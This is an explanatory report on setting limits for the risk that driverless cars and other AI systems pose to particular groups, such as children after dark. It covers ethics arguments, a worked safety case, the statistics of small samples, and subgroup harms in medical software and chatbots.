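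Menon and Alexander take two examples of risk profiles from earlier work. "Fairness in improvement" means trying to reduce all risks by the same amount, and "fairness in outcome" means trying to reduce them all to the same level. Two of the designs in the earlier example roughly fit these profiles when they are applied to groups. Design B lowers adults' risk by 0.32 injuries per million hours and children's by 0.4, which is nearly an equal improvement. Design C leaves adults at 0.74 and children at 0.8, which is nearly an equal outcome. Design A fits neither profile, so a company that chose it would have to write down another principle, such as least total harm. Menon and Alexander think the public is entitled to know about such choices.

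The method requires a company to state its ethics but places few limits on what they can be. Menon and Alexander assume compliance with human rights law and recommend no ethical principles beyond that. A company could therefore complete the safety case for a car that favours passengers over pedestrians if it could argue that this fits public expectations. Menon and Alexander also had not yet applied the method to a real vehicle.

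Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, set a more demanding test. Their top claim is that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. To support this, the company fills in three tables, which they call matrices. One lists the benefits to each group, another the residual risks, and the third any constraints on people's control over their own lives, such as being unable to opt out. The justice argument then uses all three tables:

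1. The company removes unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. Nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained.
2. The company checks that the system would not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Specialists from several fields discuss the remaining distribution with the affected groups or their representatives. They move back and forth between their intuitions, general principles and practical facts until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, helps to stop the most powerful participants from dominating.

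If the company can't remove the unacceptable combinations, the working assumption of Porter and colleagues is that it should not deploy the system.

For design A, the risk table would show that children's risk rises, and the autonomy table would show that they can't avoid the cars, which looks like a failure at step 1. But if design A were electric, the company could argue that children also gain cleaner air, which Porter and colleagues count among the benefits to pedestrians. The case would then depend on whether cleaner air makes up for more injuries. Bonnefon and colleagues ruled out that exchange, and a company using these tables would be wise to do the same.

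The result also depends on which groups have their own rows. Porter and colleagues put pedestrians and local residents in one group in their robotaxi example, although they later mention changes to protect vulnerable subgroups. In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) filled in similar tables for an imaginary city that wants to replace 50 diesel buses with automated electric vehicles. The options were 500 small cars, a mix of 250 small cars and 25 buses, or 175 shuttles carrying up to eight passengers each. The tables for access to transport and freedom of choice had separate rows for lone travellers, large families, young families, disabled people with parking permits, and people over 60.

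The safety results, however, gave only one rank per fleet, with the shuttles first. McDermid and colleagues describe the conflict between maximising overall safety and giving each person an equal right to it, but a single rank can't show that conflict. Their traveller groups also include no pedestrians. The example does its intended job of showing how to weigh different concerns well. The shuttles came out best on most measures, and the team suggested adding some small cars for lone travellers and retraining the bus drivers. But a city that copied the tables would learn more about which groups can use the vehicles, such as people with prams, than about which groups the vehicles are more likely to hit.

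### Why a case may need all three

Suppose a car is slow to detect children after dark. Claims about each hazard let engineers find the problem, but the company could still treat it as minor if the overall risk is acceptable. If the top-level claim also includes a condition on the risk to each group, the problem can block approval. If every remedy would shift risk or inconvenience to somebody else, the company has to justify its choice in the ethical argument.

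The three parts need to use the same figures, or the ethical argument may describe an earlier version of the car. Under a sensible rule in the UK Government report, a company should revise its safety case report if it changes the priority of the car's driving rules in a way that might alter the balance of risk between classes of road user. The company should also review the ethical argument after such a change.

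A small company running a slow shuttle on a private site may not need a separate ethics document. A page that names the people exposed and gives the reasons for the design could be enough. The group claims and the condition at the top are harder to leave out, because each is little use without the other.

### Choosing the groups

A company can define groups by the physical cause of an error, such as height, contrast with the background, outline or way of moving. Engineers can reproduce these features in a test and often address them. These groups also include people whom no legal category covers, such as short adults or people pushing bicycles. But engineers can list only the causes they know about. For example, some detectors missed more women than men at night, and nobody has established why.

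A safety case can use legal categories such as age, disability, race and sex even when the cause of unequal errors is unknown, and these categories match the duties of public authorities. But they can be too broad for engineering. "Disabled people" includes a deaf man whom a camera detects as reliably as it detects anyone else and a woman who moves backwards in her wheelchair, so an average for the whole category could hide her risk. Companies may also hesitate to record personal characteristics. The UK Government report suggests that checking collisions and near misses for discrimination could be a lawful reason to process data such as a pedestrian's detected gender.

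The third approach is to collect failures and look for what they have in common. This can uncover groups that nobody thought to list, such as people who stand side-on with their legs hidden, or children getting off school buses. Some patterns will be due to chance, so a company should confirm each one with fresh data. This approach also can't find people who are missing from the records because no sensor detected them.

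These approaches work best together. A company could start with the legal categories, ask which physical features might cause errors for each, and test those features. It could then compare the results by legal category. If the system still makes more errors with children than with adults of the same height in the image, the engineers should check whether clothing or movement explains the difference. The company can keep searching for clusters after launch.

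The list of combinations to test has to stay short, because five characteristics with three values each give 243, far too many to test separately. It makes sense to choose those in which one difficulty adds to another, such as small children in the dark or wheelchair users behind parked cars, and to give reasons for leaving out the rest.

### A worked argument for child pedestrians at night

The following argument combines claims about hazards with a group condition. All the figures are invented.

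- **Top claim:** the residual risk to child pedestrians after dark is acceptable in the operating domain.
- **Operating domain:** city streets in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h.
- **Group:** pedestrians aged 3 to 12, with or without an adult. The tests cover heights from 0.95 to 1.5 metres.
- **Night:** sunset to sunrise, which includes winter afternoons.
- **Acceptance criterion:** at most 1.0 serious injury per million hours that these children spend near the cars after dark. The human baseline is 2.0.

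The top claim rests on five subclaims, which follow the chain from an encounter to an injury.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: a car and a child are on course to meet at most 1,000 times per million hours | Roadside counts along the planned routes | Counts made in June miss the dark walk home from school in December |
| Detection: the car detects at least 996 of every 1,000 children early enough to stop | Complete encounters on roads and test tracks, with all sensors running | The car's recordings leave out children whom no sensor detected |
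| Braking: at most half of the late detections end in a collision | Track tests with child-sized dummies that appear late | The dummies move steadily, while real children stop, turn back or run |
| Injury: at most one collision in five causes a serious injury | Crash data and computer models of children's bodies | The models are based mainly on adults |
| Other collisions: those that happen despite timely detection cause at most 0.5 serious injuries per million hours | Simulations and near misses in road trials | The simulated children are more predictable than real ones |

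"Early enough" means before the car is within its stopping distance, which is 25 metres at 50 km/h. If all five subclaims hold, late detections cause at most 1,000 × 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 serious injuries per million hours. The other collisions add 0.5, so the total is at most 0.9 and the criterion is met.

The margin is thin. If one collision in three caused a serious injury instead of one in five, the total would be about 1.2 and the top claim would be false. The multiplication also assumes that the factors don't rise together. If the car detects children late mainly on dark roads where it is also driving fast, the collisions will be worse than average, and 0.4 will be too low.

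Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. The company has to answer each defeater with evidence or admit that it remains open. For example, to check whether children are missing from the car's recordings, the company could put cameras beside the road and compare their footage with what the car detected. Working out how many encounters it would need to support the detection claim is a separate problem, and it is hard for such a small group.

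### When a subclaim fails

Suppose the tests show that the car detects 10 children in 1,000 too late, when only 4 are permitted. Children's risk is then 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 serious injuries per million hours, which is lower than with human drivers but above the limit.

The engineers find that 8 of the 10 late detections happen on unlit streets, which account for only a fifth of the encounters. If children also spend a fifth of their hours near the cars on unlit streets, their risk is 4.5 there and 0.75 on lit streets. The figure for children at night averaged these two risks, so it greatly understated the danger on unlit streets.

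The company has several possible responses. The table assumes that slowing down also makes injuries less severe and prevents some of the other collisions.

| Response | Late detections per 1,000 encounters | Children's risk near the cars | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1.5 | None |
| Slow to 30 km/h after dark | 3 | 0.45 | Longer journeys and more traffic |
| Avoid unlit streets | 2.5 | 0.75 | Some residents lose the service |
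| Add a thermal camera | 3 | 0.8 | More braking for no reason |
| Retrain on more night images of children | 6 | 1.1 | Detection of other groups may get worse |
| Do not drive after dark | Not applicable | 2.0, from human drivers | Everyone keeps the risk of human driving |

Slowing down helps children most, but a five-kilometre trip at steady speed would take ten minutes instead of six. Loba and colleagues point out that a car's speed settings trade everyone's mobility against their physical safety. Slow cars can also cause congestion and tempt other drivers to overtake. In Menon and Alexander's example, congestion delays an ambulance several streets away. A count of children hit by cars would not include anyone harmed by that delay. The company could reduce these effects by slowing its cars only where the street is dark or parked vehicles block the view.

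Keeping the cars off unlit streets removes the worst danger. If the human baseline of 2.0 also holds on those streets, children there are safer with human drivers than with these cars. But people who live there would have to walk from the nearest lit street at night. If their districts are already badly served, this is the kind of inequality that Porter and colleagues want a company to check for in the second step of their justice argument.

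A company should be able to narrow the safety problem only so far. Under recommendation 1 of the UK Government report, the operating domain has to cover every class of road user who can reasonably be expected there, so a company couldn't describe an ordinary city street as free of children. Recommendation 26 rules out requiring vulnerable road users to wear or carry something that makes them easier to detect.

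A thermal camera would help the car detect children who are hard to see in the dark. But if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it will also brake for false alarms from both. Passengers and people in the vehicles behind would bear most of the risk from this unnecessary braking. The company should therefore measure sudden braking, rear-end collisions and the detection of children before and after adding the camera.

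Retraining disrupts driving the least, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In this example it isn't enough on its own. It can also narrow one gap while widening another, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues found. After retraining, the company needs to repeat the tests for every listed group, using images the detector wasn't trained on.

Refusing to deploy is right if the car would be more dangerous to children than human drivers and no other measure changes that, or if the company can't establish the risk at all. Here, cancelling the whole night service would leave children at 2.0, which is worse than the 1.5 that failed the test. Running the service only on lit streets or at a lower speed would protect them better than either full deployment or none. A strict limit is still useful, because without it the company could have stopped at 1.5 and reported that it had beaten the human baseline.

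### Do fairness claims weaken a safety case?

Safety engineers have good reason to be wary of adding fairness to a safety case. These documents are already very long, and a reviewer who reads thirty pages about equality has less time to check the brakes. Loba and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work that everything in a risk argument must play a direct part in the causal chain to the hazard, which excludes statements about a company's values.

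A claim that the car detects children in time belongs in the safety case, because a late detection is part of the chain that ends in an injury. Fares, jobs and access to the service may matter a great deal, but they are not part of that chain and belong in the ethical argument. If the safety case included such concerns, a company could offset a poor safety result with a good one for air quality. McDermid and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring each option to meet the thresholds for safety and the other concerns before anyone makes trade-offs. For a driverless car, the safety threshold should include the risk limit for each group.

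Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Porter and colleagues repeatedly warn against using their template as a checklist, but a warning won't stop a company that has a launch date to meet. The company could list twelve groups and write "bias assessed, no significant concerns" beside each, and its case would look more thorough than one with a single genuine test on children.

Reviewers can make this harder by asking the company to set the limit for each group before testing and to state what it will do if the car fails. They can also ask what result would have changed the company's decision. If no result would have, the claim should not count as evidence.

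## How much evidence does a claim about a small group need?

A claim about a small group needs about as many observations of that group as the same claim about the whole population needs overall. If a claim about pedestrians takes 750 faultless tests to support, an equally strong claim about children takes 750 faultless tests with children. A company can run that many detection tests with some effort, but it can't gather enough evidence about deaths in a small group, even with the largest fleet on the road today.

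### How precise are the existing tests?

A measured miss rate is an estimate, because a different set of children would have given a somewhat different figure. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% margin. If researchers repeated a test many times with new people, the measured rate plus or minus the margin would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a miss rate m measured on n people:

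margin = 1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ n)

The table applies this to Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested.

| Group | Number of people | Missed | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 5.24% | 0.3 points |
| Children | 591 | 26.06% | 3.5 points |
| Children at night | 71 | 33.80% | 11 points |

The gap between children and adults is much larger than these margins, even at night, but claims about smaller differences are less secure. Faster R-CNN missed 25% of children by day and 34% at night, but the margin on that 9-point rise is about 12 points, so the data don't show that darkness made this detector worse at detecting children. Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times, but that doesn't narrow the margin because it adds no children. Margins shrink only with the square root of the number of children, so reducing the margin on the night miss rate to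 3.5 points would take about 700 children.

Even these margins are optimistic, because the formula treats each person as a separate trial. The 20,115 people with age labels appeared in at most 5,933 photographs, or more than three per photograph. People in the same picture share the light, the weather and often the distance from the camera, so a detector that misses one child in a dim group will probably miss the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by the design effect:

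design effect = 1 + (g − 1) × r

Here g is the number of group members per picture, and r measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 71 children appeared three to a picture and r was 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The children would provide as much information as about 36 unrelated children, and the margin of error would grow from 11 points to nearly 16.

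Video makes the problem worse. In one of the test videos from Liu and colleagues, the 64,678 labelled boxes belong to only 35 tracked identities, and the 7,770 boxes around cane users belong to three. The simple formula would give a margin of about one point for those 7,770 boxes, which is far too narrow for a sample of three people.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, accounted for related photographs when estimating uncertainty. Their 194 test photographs formed 109 groups, for example because one person had uploaded several, so they repeatedly drew whole groups at random. Their best model told manual from powered wheelchairs correctly 92.1% of the time, with an interval from 88.3% to 95.6%. The simple formula gives almost the same interval, so the grouping had little effect on the interval in that test,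 but confirming this required the check.

### What a clean record shows

If a detector finds every child in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of testing n people without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

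For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

The test images in the first section's example showed 9,700 adults and 300 children. If the detector had found all of them, the upper limit would be 0.03% for adults and 1% for children, about 32 times higher.

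In the previous section's worked argument, the company claimed that its car detects at least 996 of every 1,000 children in time at night. Supporting this claim takes 3 ÷ 0.004 = 750 encounters with no late detections. With one late detection, it takes about 1,190 encounters, and with two, about 1,570.

The company should plan for more than 750 encounters, because a good car can fail the test by chance. A car that detects 2 children in 1,000 too late has half the error rate the claim allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 750 encounters without a late detection. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the company would need a test of about 4,900 encounters that allows up to 12 late detections. At the worked argument's highest rate of 1,000 encounters per million hours, collecting that many in ordinary driving would require children to spend nearly five million hours near the cars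 in the dark.

The value of a clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A driving log with no late detections is weak evidence of safety if it lists only the children the car detected.

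However, an upper limit is not a best guess. Thirty clean encounters give a limit of 10%, but that does not mean the car detects one child in ten too late. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to age and gender groups in drug trials, and warns that it can make some side effects look more frequent than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the result becomes even more pessimistic when analysts combine several limits, as a company might when it multiplies the limits for each step from an encounter to an injury.

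Too much caution can lead to a worse choice. Suppose an old sensor had one late detection in 3,000 encounters with children, and a new sensor had none in 300. The upper limits on their rates of late detection are 0.16% and 1%, so a company that compared only the limits would keep the old sensor, mainly because it had tested the old one more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should use everything they know and base the decision on the full range of plausible values.

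### From detection tests to deaths

Koopman and Widen cite an American rate of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure in *Driving to Safety* is 275 million miles because they used a slightly lower death rate.

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, which is about enough for a claim about the population as a whole. But the calculation requires that there be no deaths, and the national death rate includes roads unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives. Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

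If a group makes up 1% of road deaths, human drivers kill one of its members about every 7.4 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is no deadlier to this group would take about 22 billion miles without such a death, or 82 times Waymo's total mileage. A fleet that drove ten million miles a week would need 43 years to cover that distance.

Injuries are much more common. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, which changes the outlook considerably.

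| Outcome | Miles without an event, for everyone together | Miles without an event, for a group with 1% of the events |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 222 million | 22 billion |
| Reported injury | 3.9 million | 390 million |

A large fleet could drive 390 million miles within a few years. It would probably injure somebody from the group in that time, so it would need to drive further, but the company could still make a useful comparison of injuries if it records who was hurt.

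Measuring a rate takes more evidence than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human rates. For the 1% group, it would take about 880 billion miles, nearly a third of what Americans drive in a year. More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared classical methods with several Bayesian ones, which combine new data with prior beliefs, and the required mileage was prohibitively high in every example.

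All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. Koopman and Widen note that miles are hard to combine across software upgrades. Waymo combines miles from different software releases in most of its analyses because separating them would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect on safety, but some of those miles were driven by software the cars no longer use.

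### Combined groups and many comparisons

Groups defined by several characteristics quickly become small. Children at night were 71 of the 20,115 people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age. If one child in 200 used a wheelchair, the expected number of child wheelchair users at night would be about 0.4. At that rate, finding 750 child wheelchair users at night would require labelling more than 40 million pedestrians. Specialised collections may not provide enough examples either. Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, excluded 116 candidate pictures because they showed children.

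Separate results for children, wheelchair users and night driving don't show the risk to a child in a wheelchair at night. Suppose a car detects 0.1% of adults too late by day, and that this rate doubles for children, triples in the dark and quadruples for wheelchair users. The rate for a child in a wheelchair at night is then 2.4% if the effects multiply, but 0.7% if the increases add up. About 125 encounters with such children without a late detection would make the higher figure implausible, so even a fairly small test could rule out the worst combinations.

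Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, which is false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a car that treats 20 groups identically has a 64% chance of appearing to treat at least one differently, assuming the tests are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. If 20 upper limits must all hold at once, this turns the rule of three into a rule of six, so the company needs 1,500 error-free encounters per group instead of 750. This is another reason to keep the list of groups short.

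Li and colleagues described no correction for multiple comparisons in their 32 tests of children against adults. If there had been no real gaps, one or two tests would probably have been significant by chance, but 30 were, so the result doesn't depend on the correction. An isolated gap of two or three points in one detector would be more doubtful.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal safety

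A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test included too few people. Waymo illustrates this with a school exam. If 30% of students in a district fail, and 10 of the 20 students in one class fail, the difference is not statistically significant, because the plausible range for the class's failure rate, about 24% to 92%, includes 30%.

In a nighttime test by Li and colleagues, the detector ALFNet missed 73.95% of darker-skinned people and 73.48% of lighter-skinned people. These rates are almost identical, but the darker-skinned group contained only about 119 people, so the true gap could be 9 points in either direction.

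An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the company states the largest gap it would accept. It may claim that two groups are equally safe only if the whole plausible range of the gap lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 points, ALFNet's result at night would not be enough to claim equal safety. A one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is often enough for safety because the concern is that the car might detect children less well than adults.

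Suppose the true miss rate is 5% for both children and adults, and the company has plenty of data on adults. To have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, it would need about 120 children for a margin of 5 points, 730 for 2 points and 2,900 for 1 point. Choosing the margin is a judgement about safety. One point is small compared with a miss rate of 5%, but if the car detects only 0.2% of adults too late, a one-point margin would allow a rate six times as high for children.

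### Ways to gather more evidence

The most direct remedy is to deliberately include more people from the small group, as Liu and colleagues did with mobility aids. The overall result then needs reweighting, because it depends on the mix of people tested. If half of the people in a test were children, Faster R-CNN's overall miss rate would be about 16%, compared with 6% for the mix in the existing photographs that Li and colleagues labelled. Extra pictures of the same people help much less than extra people. A company that can recruit and pay real users of mobility aids should prefer them to actors, such as the students whom Liu and colleagues filmed.

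Track tests let engineers choose the distance, speed and darkness without endangering anyone. At ten minutes each, 750 runs would take 125 hours. But 750 runs with one dummy are mostly evidence about that dummy. Doing 25 runs with each of 30 dummies of different sizes, in different clothes and wheelchairs, would reveal much more, although dummies don't behave like children.

A simulator can produce millions of encounters, so the rule of three can give a tiny upper limit on the failure rate for simulated children. That limit applies to real children only to the extent that engineers have checked the simulator against reality. Even if its predictions matched what happened in 300 real encounters, it could still be wrong in 1% of real encounters overall, which is more than the 0.4% rate of late detections in the worked argument. Simulation is therefore better for finding dangerous situations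 to test on a track than for proving that failures are rare.

Near misses provide more data than crashes because they happen more often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives this as the main reason for counting disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. But the link between near misses and injuries may differ by group. If there were 100 near misses for every injured adult but only 20 for every injured child, equal near-miss rates would hide a fivefold difference in injury rates.

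Statistical models can borrow strength by using data on other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Suppose a car detects 2 of 10 child wheelchair users too late, while the rate for all pedestrians is 1%. A model that gives the general rate the weight of 90 encounters would estimate (2 + 0.9) ÷ 100 = 2.9% for the small group. This is sensible if the group resembles everyone else, but a group with a true rate of 1% would have two or more late detections in only about one in 230 such tests, so the estimate probably understates a real problem. The company should report the raw count beside the estimate. Borrowing is easier to defend when it is based on a physical cause, for example when data on short adults are used to estimate how height affects detection.

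Some evidence can come only after release. Kalra and Paddock call for regulations that adapt as the technology develops, and a stopping rule is one way to do this. Suppose the limit is one serious injury to children per million hours, and children spend a million hours near the fleet in its first year. The company could promise to pause the service if the number of serious injuries to children reaches a set threshold.

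| Pause after | Chance of a pause if the risk is at the limit | Chance of a pause if the risk is three times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 serious injuries | 26% | 80% |
| 3 serious injuries | 8% | 58% |
| 4 serious injuries | 2% | 35% |

No threshold for pausing works very well, because an early pause may needlessly return children to more dangerous human drivers, while a late one allows more injuries. The company should therefore also respond to earlier signs of trouble, such as late detections or a car driving past a stopped school bus. It should set these rules before launch, because afterwards each pause will cost it money.

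Drug companies face a similar problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, with a planned enrollment of 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.4 cases per 1,000. The researchers expected a few cases anyway, so they included comparison groups. A city could likewise record how often human drivers injure children on the same streets at the same hours, which would show whether a cluster of injuries near driverless cars was unusual.

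### Labelling people and protecting their privacy

All these methods require somebody to decide who belongs to which group. The two people who labelled the photographs for Li and colleagues agreed closely on age, scoring between 0.83 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they could still agree on a wrong label, for example if both mistook a short adult for a child.

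Small labelling errors matter more when one group is much larger than the other. If the labellers had mistaken 1% of the adults for children, about a third of the 591 "children" would have been adults. If Faster R-CNN missed those adults at the usual adult rate, its true miss rate for children would be about 36%, not the measured 26%. Random errors like these tend to make the gap between groups look smaller. Other errors can exaggerate it, for example if labellers mistake distant adults for children and the detector tends to miss people who look small.

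Skin tone is harder to judge because street lighting and camera settings change how it looks. Li and colleagues used skin tone for only one of their four collections because the other three contained few darker-skinned people. Labels for test conditions can also be unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues found perfect agreement on whether a wheelchair was occupied but agreement of only 0.05 on how much of it was hidden, so their data couldn't reliably show whether hidden parts caused errors.

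Recording such traits can also conflict with privacy law. British and EU data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or concern someone's health, and a company needs a specific legal ground to use them. A record of a pedestrian's skin tone or wheelchair use may well fall under these rules if the person is identifiable. Age and sex don't get this special protection, but they are still personal data when linked to an identifiable person.

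Ahmed and colleagues blurred faces before releasing their pictures, which protects people's privacy but removes clues to age and skin tone. Tests with consenting volunteers avoid much of this conflict, though the volunteers may not resemble the people on a city's streets. For street recordings, a company could label people before blurring them, keep only the totals for each group and delete the rest. That would protect pedestrians' privacy better, but an independent reviewer could no longer check whether the labels were right.

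## What follows for accepting the risks of other AI systems?

The main rules for accepting the risks of the most capable AI models set no limit on the risk to any one group. They cover catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, and for most catastrophes, breaking down the risk by group would add little. But AI systems can also harm people one at a time, as cars do. Medical software can miss a disease, and a chatbot can respond badly to someone who is thinking about suicide. Much of the reasoning about driverless cars also applies to harms like these.

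### What the thresholds for advanced AI measure

Most AI companies' safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model can do. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is whether a model could give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A company whose model reaches such a threshold needs stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

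*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that companies decide how likely and how severe a harm they would tolerate, and use that decision to set capability thresholds. Companies would then base release decisions mainly on capabilities, because estimates of risk were too unreliable. An engineer makes a similar choice by testing how far away a car detects a child instead of predicting injuries. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI developers should write safety cases too. Google now prepares one when a model reaches a critical threshold.

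The European Union has adopted much the same approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. A company that signs the code has to define measurable tiers of capability for each risk, add a safety margin and release the model only if the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company chooses the acceptable level itself but has to do so in advance, so it can't relax the limit when a release date approaches.

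The code mentions groups, but not in its test for accepting a risk. Companies may consult vulnerable groups when they gather information, and a report of a serious incident must identify "the victim or affected group". When companies list possible risks, they must draw on examples that include non-discrimination and public mental health. For risks outside four specified categories (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control), a company may use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers don't suit the risk. It could therefore set a limit for harm to teenagers' mental health, but it could also conclude that this harm is not a systemic risk.

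OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses 50 deaths in its limit on major industrial accidents, but it also limits the risk to each individual. OpenAI sets no individual limit in this framework. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, each would be a separate incident with one death, well below the threshold.

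Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. The company promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and says it aims to ensure that benefits exceed costs for the world at large. Like a positive risk balance, this compares totals and doesn't show who bears the costs.

The choice of baseline also matters here. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company may consider whether other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. A carmaker could make the same argument by comparing its cars with a rival's dangerous ones. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

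| Policy | What the threshold concerns | Limit on any group's risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Samwald and colleagues | Capability, with estimates of risk optional | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Capability, and the severity of a single incident | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability or use, then overall risk against benefits | None |
| Google, April 2026 | Capability, then the risk left after safeguards | None |

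A capability threshold identifies models that are dangerously good at something. The detectors in the road studies endangered children because they performed poorly, and a chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal teenager has the same kind of fault. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as acceptable for the severe risks the framework covers, however badly it serves one group of users. Google and Anthropic reasonably handle other harms through separate policies, but a regulator who sees only the catastrophic-risk documents won't learn whether the product is safe for children.

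### Medical AI

Software that looks for disease in medical scans closely resembles a pedestrian detector. It has a defined task, a hospital can count the patients, and later diagnoses can show which cases the software missed. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of AI-based medical devices to report how well the devices perform for subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races. These results give a reviewer evidence about each group but don't settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

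Results by group can also mislead if they measure the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems were using a program that ranked patients for extra care by the predicted cost of their care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

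A reviewer who checked only the cost predictions for each group would have found nothing wrong. A subgroup test therefore has to measure the harm itself, or something known to be connected to it.

### How 0.15% becomes more than a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the categories overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these shares at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the first share has stayed the same, it represents at least 1.5 million people.

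Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. In the terms used for cars, the 0.15% measures exposure, and the risk depends on what happens in the conversations. Even so, an average would reveal little about how this group is treated. If the chatbot responded badly to every one of these users and well to everyone else, it would still have treated 99.85% of its users well. Under the T ÷ p bound, a group with 0.15% of the exposure could face a risk up to 667 times the overall limit without the system breaching that limit.

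OpenAI also reported that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by an estimated 65%. The company didn't publish the rate before or after the update, so it could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one response a week, 42,000 of those responses would still fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. That is progress, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

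Even the 0.15% is uncertain, because software has to find a rare kind of conversation among many others. Suppose the true share is 0.15% and the software finds 90% of these users, but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and 0.8 million wrongly, so the measured share would be 0.23%. Judging the responses is also hard. Clinicians who rated whether a response was desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

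OpenAI's estimates combine all ages, countries and languages. An overall fall of 65% could include a much smaller fall, or even a rise, among teenagers.

### Safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI has since introduced safeguards for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, they apply automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17, or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The August 2026 launch let outside testers compare the same product before and after the change.

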